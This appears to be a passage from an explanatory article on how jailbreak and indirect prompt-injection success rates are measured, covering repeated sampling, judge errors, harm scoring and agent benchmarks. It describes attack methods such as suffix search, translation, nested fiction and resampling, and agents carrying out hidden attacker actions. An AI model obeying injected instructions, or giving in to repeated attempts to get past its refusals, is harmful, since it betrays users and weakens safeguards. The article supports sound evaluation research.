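The name "attack success rate" is also misleading, because the figure is usually a share of requests and not of attacks. If an attacker collects K replies to each request, a common definition is

success rate = share of requests for which the judge flags at least one of the K replies

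and K can be anything from one to several thousand.

### One attempt or 392?

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a well-known paper that compared a new attack, Generation Exploitation, with GCG, the suffix search. The paper reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for the new attack and 0.31 for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers collected eight replies under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they generated a single reply, using the suffix from the last of 500 search steps.

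If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. A request that a model refuses 99 times out of 100 would almost certainly count as broken. The 0.89 is an estimate of how often at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while the 0.31 is an estimate of how often a single reply does, so comparing them doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 suffixes GCG produced along the way, so that it gets the same number of chances.

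The formula can't convert GCG's 0.31 into a rate for 392 attempts, because it applies to one request at a time. If each attempt had a 31% chance of succeeding on every request, 392 attempts would break all of them. If the attack always worked on 31% of requests and never on the rest, the rate would stay at 31%.

This spread between requests explained another of the original paper's findings. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated its experiment with 49 replies per request at each sampling setting. With one attempt, the success rate on Llama 2 13B Chat stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting. With 49 attempts, it rose as sampling became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. Suppose that at one setting, 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and 80 never do. At another, 15 always succeed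 and the other 85 succeed 6% of the time. The success rate for one attempt is 20% at both settings. For 49 attempts, it is 20% at the first setting and 96% at the second.

An attack therefore needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. The study with the 160 requests compared 17 attacks, each with about 50 attempts, against plain requests with one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with very random output, and the success rate was 0.83. In the earlier study, the best attack scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little, and some of the requests were barely harmful to begin with. But the earlier figures no longer show that most of the attacks did better than repeating the plain request.

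### How success grows with the number of attempts

Which of two attacks is stronger can depend on the number of attempts, even when both get the same number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that makes small random changes to the text of a request was weaker than the other with one attempt but stronger with 15.

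They explain such reversals by giving each request its own chance of success per attempt, θ. After N attempts, the share of requests still unbroken is the average of (1 − θ)^N over all requests. If the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this average would be exactly 1/(N + 1), so half the requests would survive one attempt and a tenth would survive nine. Feng and colleagues allow for more general spreads by assuming that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N this gives

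success rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α)

where C depends on both parameters. The exponent α describes how many requests have a chance close to zero. When α is small, many do, and the success rate climbs slowly.

Anyone who has measured the rate at a smaller number of attempts n can eliminate C:

success rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − rate after n) · (n/N)^α

For example, suppose two attacks each break half the requests within 100 attempts, but α is 0.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The formula predicts that within 1,000 attempts, the first will break 80% of requests and the second 60%. In tests by Feng and colleagues, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

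The formula also predicts that every request will eventually succeed, because under a Beta distribution no request has a success probability of exactly zero. After a hundred failures, a tester can't tell whether a request never succeeds or succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. Forecasts far beyond the tested range therefore depend more on the assumed curve than on the data.

If an attacker needs only one harmful reply, it makes sense to count a request as broken after a single success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request only if all k attempts succeed, which measures how reliable an attack is. If each attempt independently succeeds 90% of the time, at least one of ten is almost certain to succeed, but all ten succeed only 35% of the time. The success rate under this second rule falls as attempts are added, so readers can't interpret a table of success rates unless it states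 which rule was used.

Attacks allowed the same number of attempts can still use different amounts of computation. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks on the small open model Vicuna-7B, using 50 harmful requests. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of them, and one that wraps the request in nested fiction succeeded on 32%. The rewriting attack had run five searches of up to five rounds each, while the fiction attack had produced one reply. When both could produce at most five replies, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the fiction attack's rose to 66%. This change also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of replies can't explain the whole reversal. The rewriting attack also still needed extra model calls to revise its prompts, which were not included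 in the five-reply limit.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Rando and colleagues describe several weaknesses of using a language model as the judge. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. An attack that confuses the target model may also confuse the judge. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge will score well whether or not it works, and one that blocks everything the judge would flag will always get a perfect score.

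The effect of ordinary errors can be calculated. Let t be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The flagged replies consist of correctly flagged harmful ones and wrongly flagged harmless ones, so on average

measured rate = TPR · t + FPR · (1 − t)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show that a judge can make two equally safe models look different. Both models in their example have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These numbers determine the judge's error rates. With half the replies harmful, an accuracy of 0.8 requires TPR − FPR = 0.6, and the measured rate is the average of TPR and FPR. For model A this gives a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, and for model B it gives 0.90 and 0.30. In 100 replies from each model,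 that means:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies flagged, out of 50 | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless replies flagged, out of 50 | 8 | 15 |
| Judge's mistakes, out of 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |

The judge misses more harmful replies from A and raises more false alarms on B. Using the same judge for both models doesn't make the comparison fair, and neither does checking that its accuracy is the same on both. A researcher who knows the error rates for each model can reverse the formula:

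t = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

which gives 0.30/0.60, or 0.5, for both models. If the TPR and FPR are equal, the formula divides by zero, because such a judge flags harmful and harmless replies equally often and its verdicts contain no information.

In practice, judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same paper, Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, which gave attack success rates of 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, but less safe under a model-based judge, which gave 64% and 36%.

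False alarms inflate the success rate much more when an attack makes repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If those mistakes are independent and each request is attempted 392 times, the judge will flag at least one reply for about 98% of requests, and the attack will appear to have a 98% success rate. An attack that draws many replies may therefore score well mainly because it gives the judge more chances to be wrong.

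Nguyen and colleagues show how much measured success rates can change when only the judging method changes. They tried eight attacks on three small open models and judged the results in three ways. The simplest was a keyword rule that counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The other two were a trained classifier and Qwen3-30B, a general language model that followed the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring scheme. The table gives the success rates for five of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

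| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Repeated refinement by another model | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Computed suffix (GCG) | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| Nested fiction | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight under the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those replies contained neither a refusal nor an answer. The classifier counted no successes for nested fiction, so it was not simply the more lenient judge. The table doesn't show which judge was right about that attack, because nobody had labelled the replies independently.

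They also sent Llama 2 7B the plain requests 100 times each. The keyword rule counted all 50 requests as broken, the classifier 80% and Qwen3-30B 50%. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%. Some of the replies that passed the keyword rule were incoherent text containing words from the request. The 42% is only one person's opinion, but it suggests that some requests can be broken just by repeating them, and that the keyword rule's count was more than double the true number.

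### Checking the judges against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with people on a much larger scale. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a common test set. One of the attacks was sending the same request several times, unchanged. People then labelled 6,642 replies from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a label of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired people who had passed a short test to label the rest. They checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

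An automated judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged every labelled reply as harmful. The human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) The labellers were told to count a reply as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its advice wouldn't work, so the other 78% were mostly refusals or evasions rather than bad advice.

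The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies. Half the replies for each combination of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. On unmodified requests, the judge that comes with HarmBench was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Moving the judges' cut-offs didn't help. For another judge, the researchers measured how often it scored a random harmful reply higher than a random harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B it did so 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%.

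These near-chance figures apply only to replies that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, rightly or wrongly. The labelled set left out the replies it had called safe, including many plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The four judges are also open models built for this task, and a stronger general model might do better. Still, a success rate counts flagged replies, so poor accuracy on them matters more than good accuracy on refusals.

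Combining several judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests, almost all the judges agreed on the wrong answer. The researchers also selected the 41 requests on which the judges had been most accurate, and average accuracy on these was 70%. Part of that improvement comes from selecting requests by their measured accuracy, since some judges will have done well on some of them by luck.

To correct the success rates, the researchers multiplied each one by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also called harmful:

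corrected rate = measured rate × precision

In the case they highlight, the attack that samples up to 10,000 altered versions of each request had the highest measured success rate of all the attacks but the lowest corrected rate. Its many attempts give the judge more opportunities for false alarms than any other attack does, so its success rate is the most likely to fall after a correction.

The correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful replies the judge missed. In the example with two equally safe models, precision is 38/46 for A and 45/60 for B, so the corrected rates are 38% and 45%. Both are below the true rate of 50%, and B still looks less safe than A. Correcting for misses too would require labeling a sample of the replies the judge passed as safe. The researchers decided against this because nearly all of those replies would have been obvious refusals.

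They recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged replies are really harmful, one flagged reply is weak evidence of harm, but there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten is harmful. This assumes the judge's mistakes are independent, and a request that consistently causes the judge to make mistakes could produce ten false alarms in a row.

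They also tracked some of the attacks and found that the flagged replies did not get clearly more harmful as the search went on. This may be because the attacks reduce the model's tendency to refuse, as experiments on the models' internals also suggest, but do little to change the content that follows. The judge had already removed most refusals from the sample, so any progress in overcoming them would hardly show.

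### How harmful, and how useful?

A yes-or-no verdict treats a vague hint and a detailed plan alike. StrongREJECT grades replies instead. The judge decides whether the reply refuses (r = 1 if it does and 0 if not), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. As Nguyen and colleagues write it, the score is

score = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal gets a score of 0, and a reply with the top rating on both scales gets 1. A reply rated 3 on both scales gets 0.5, and one rated 4 on one scale and 3 on the other gets 0.625.

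Studies often turn these scores back into a success rate by choosing a threshold, and that choice can decide which attack appears more successful. Suppose one attack scores 0.5 on every request, while another scores 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest, so both average 0.5. If success means a score above 0.5, the first attack has a success rate of 0% and the second 50%. If success means a score above 0.4, the first has 100% and the second still has 50%. Publishing the full distribution of scores avoids this problem and shows whether an attack produces many weak answers or a few strong ones.

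A detailed and convincing reply may still be wrong. Testing whether dangerous instructions work would be dangerous, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues used harmless questions with known answers in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). They trained models to refuse subjects such as mathematics and biology, attacked them with eight jailbreaks, and checked whether the answers were correct. All the jailbreaks they tested got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. They call this loss the jailbreak tax.

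The loss of accuracy in jailbroken answers can reverse a ranking of attacks based on refusals. An attack that gets answers to 90 of 100 questions, with 20% of those answers correct, gives the attacker 18 correct answers. Another that gets only 50 answers, with 80% correct, gives the attacker 40. The second attack is the greater concern for misuse, although the first is more important when checking whether the model follows its refusal policy.

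More capable models seem to lose less of their performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on several of the company's Claude models. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on five sets of questions, while Claude Opus 4.6, given the most time to reason, lost 7.7%. They advise developers not to count on jailbroken models giving poor answers. The questions were multiple-choice, so these figures may not hold when a model writes long instructions, where one mistake can ruin the rest.

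Another approach measures how much the attack changed the distribution of possible replies, whether or not any of them is harmful. KL divergence is one such measure, but a prompt that made the model answer in French would score very highly on it and do no harm. A small change in the distribution can also matter a lot. If an attack raises the chance of a harmful reply from 0.1% to 1%, the total variation distance between the distributions of "harmful" and "harmless" replies before and after the attack is only 0.009, but the chance of at least one harmful reply in 100 independent attempts rises from 10% to 63%. For safety, the chance of a harmful reply to each request is therefore more useful than a distance between distributions, and a study can estimate it only by sampling many replies and judging them accurately.

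### When the model acts

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to read email, run code or make purchases. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker wants one thing and the user another, and *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes how test suites came to measure the two separately. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the usual definitions:

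- The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's target action.
- Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, measured both without an attack and under attack.
- Success@N is the share of test cases in which at least one of N separate attempts succeeds.

An action is often easier to judge than a text. In AgentDojo, the test suite used in that paper, fixed code checks whether the target action took place, so no model has to interpret a reply. But an attack can still partly succeed, for example if an agent opens a page that the attacker planted and fills in a payment form but doesn't submit it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* notes that WASP, a test suite for web agents, records such partial progress separately from a completed attack.

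An agent can resist an attacker's instructions and still fail to complete the user's task. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in 8.4% of attacked runs, compared with 33.8% for GPT-4o-mini. By this measure Claude Haiku 4.5 is much safer, but its task completion rate also fell further under attack, from 75.0% to 52.6%, compared with a fall from 77.5% to 62.6% for GPT-4o-mini. This could happen if an agent abandons its task whenever it notices a suspicious instruction, though the figures alone don't show whether Claude Haiku 4.5 did so. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working would succeed each time it abandoned a task.

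The measured task completion rate also depends on how completion is checked. When *INFUSE* used executable tests, GPT-4o-mini completed 37.5% of tasks without an attack and 31.7% with one, a drop of 5.8 percentage points. The drop was 14.9 points when a language model was the judge. The two methods of checking whether attacks succeeded gave closer results, with average success rates across all models of 19.6% when a language model was the judge and 15.4% under fixed rules.

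Separate success rates for the attacker and the user do not show how often both succeeded in the same run. Suppose that in 100 attacked runs, the agent carries out the attacker's action in 30 and completes the user's task in 70. These two groups may not overlap at all, or all 30 may be among the 70. The overlapping runs are the most worrying, because the user sees a finished task and has no reason to check what else the agent did. A report should count the runs in which both succeeded, only the attacker did, only the user did, and neither did.

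*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attack attempts on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and also met the competition's conditions for hiding it from the user. There were 8,648 successes, or about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

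These are rates per attempt, so they can't be compared with Success@N for any N above one. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 78% chance in 300. Competition attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures and reuse what works, and a few skilled entrants may account for many of the successes. The entrants could also see the agent's full conversation, which an outsider who plants text on a web page normally couldn't. Success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts by the same attacker against the same task would better measure the risk from a persistent attacker than a rate pooled over all entrants.
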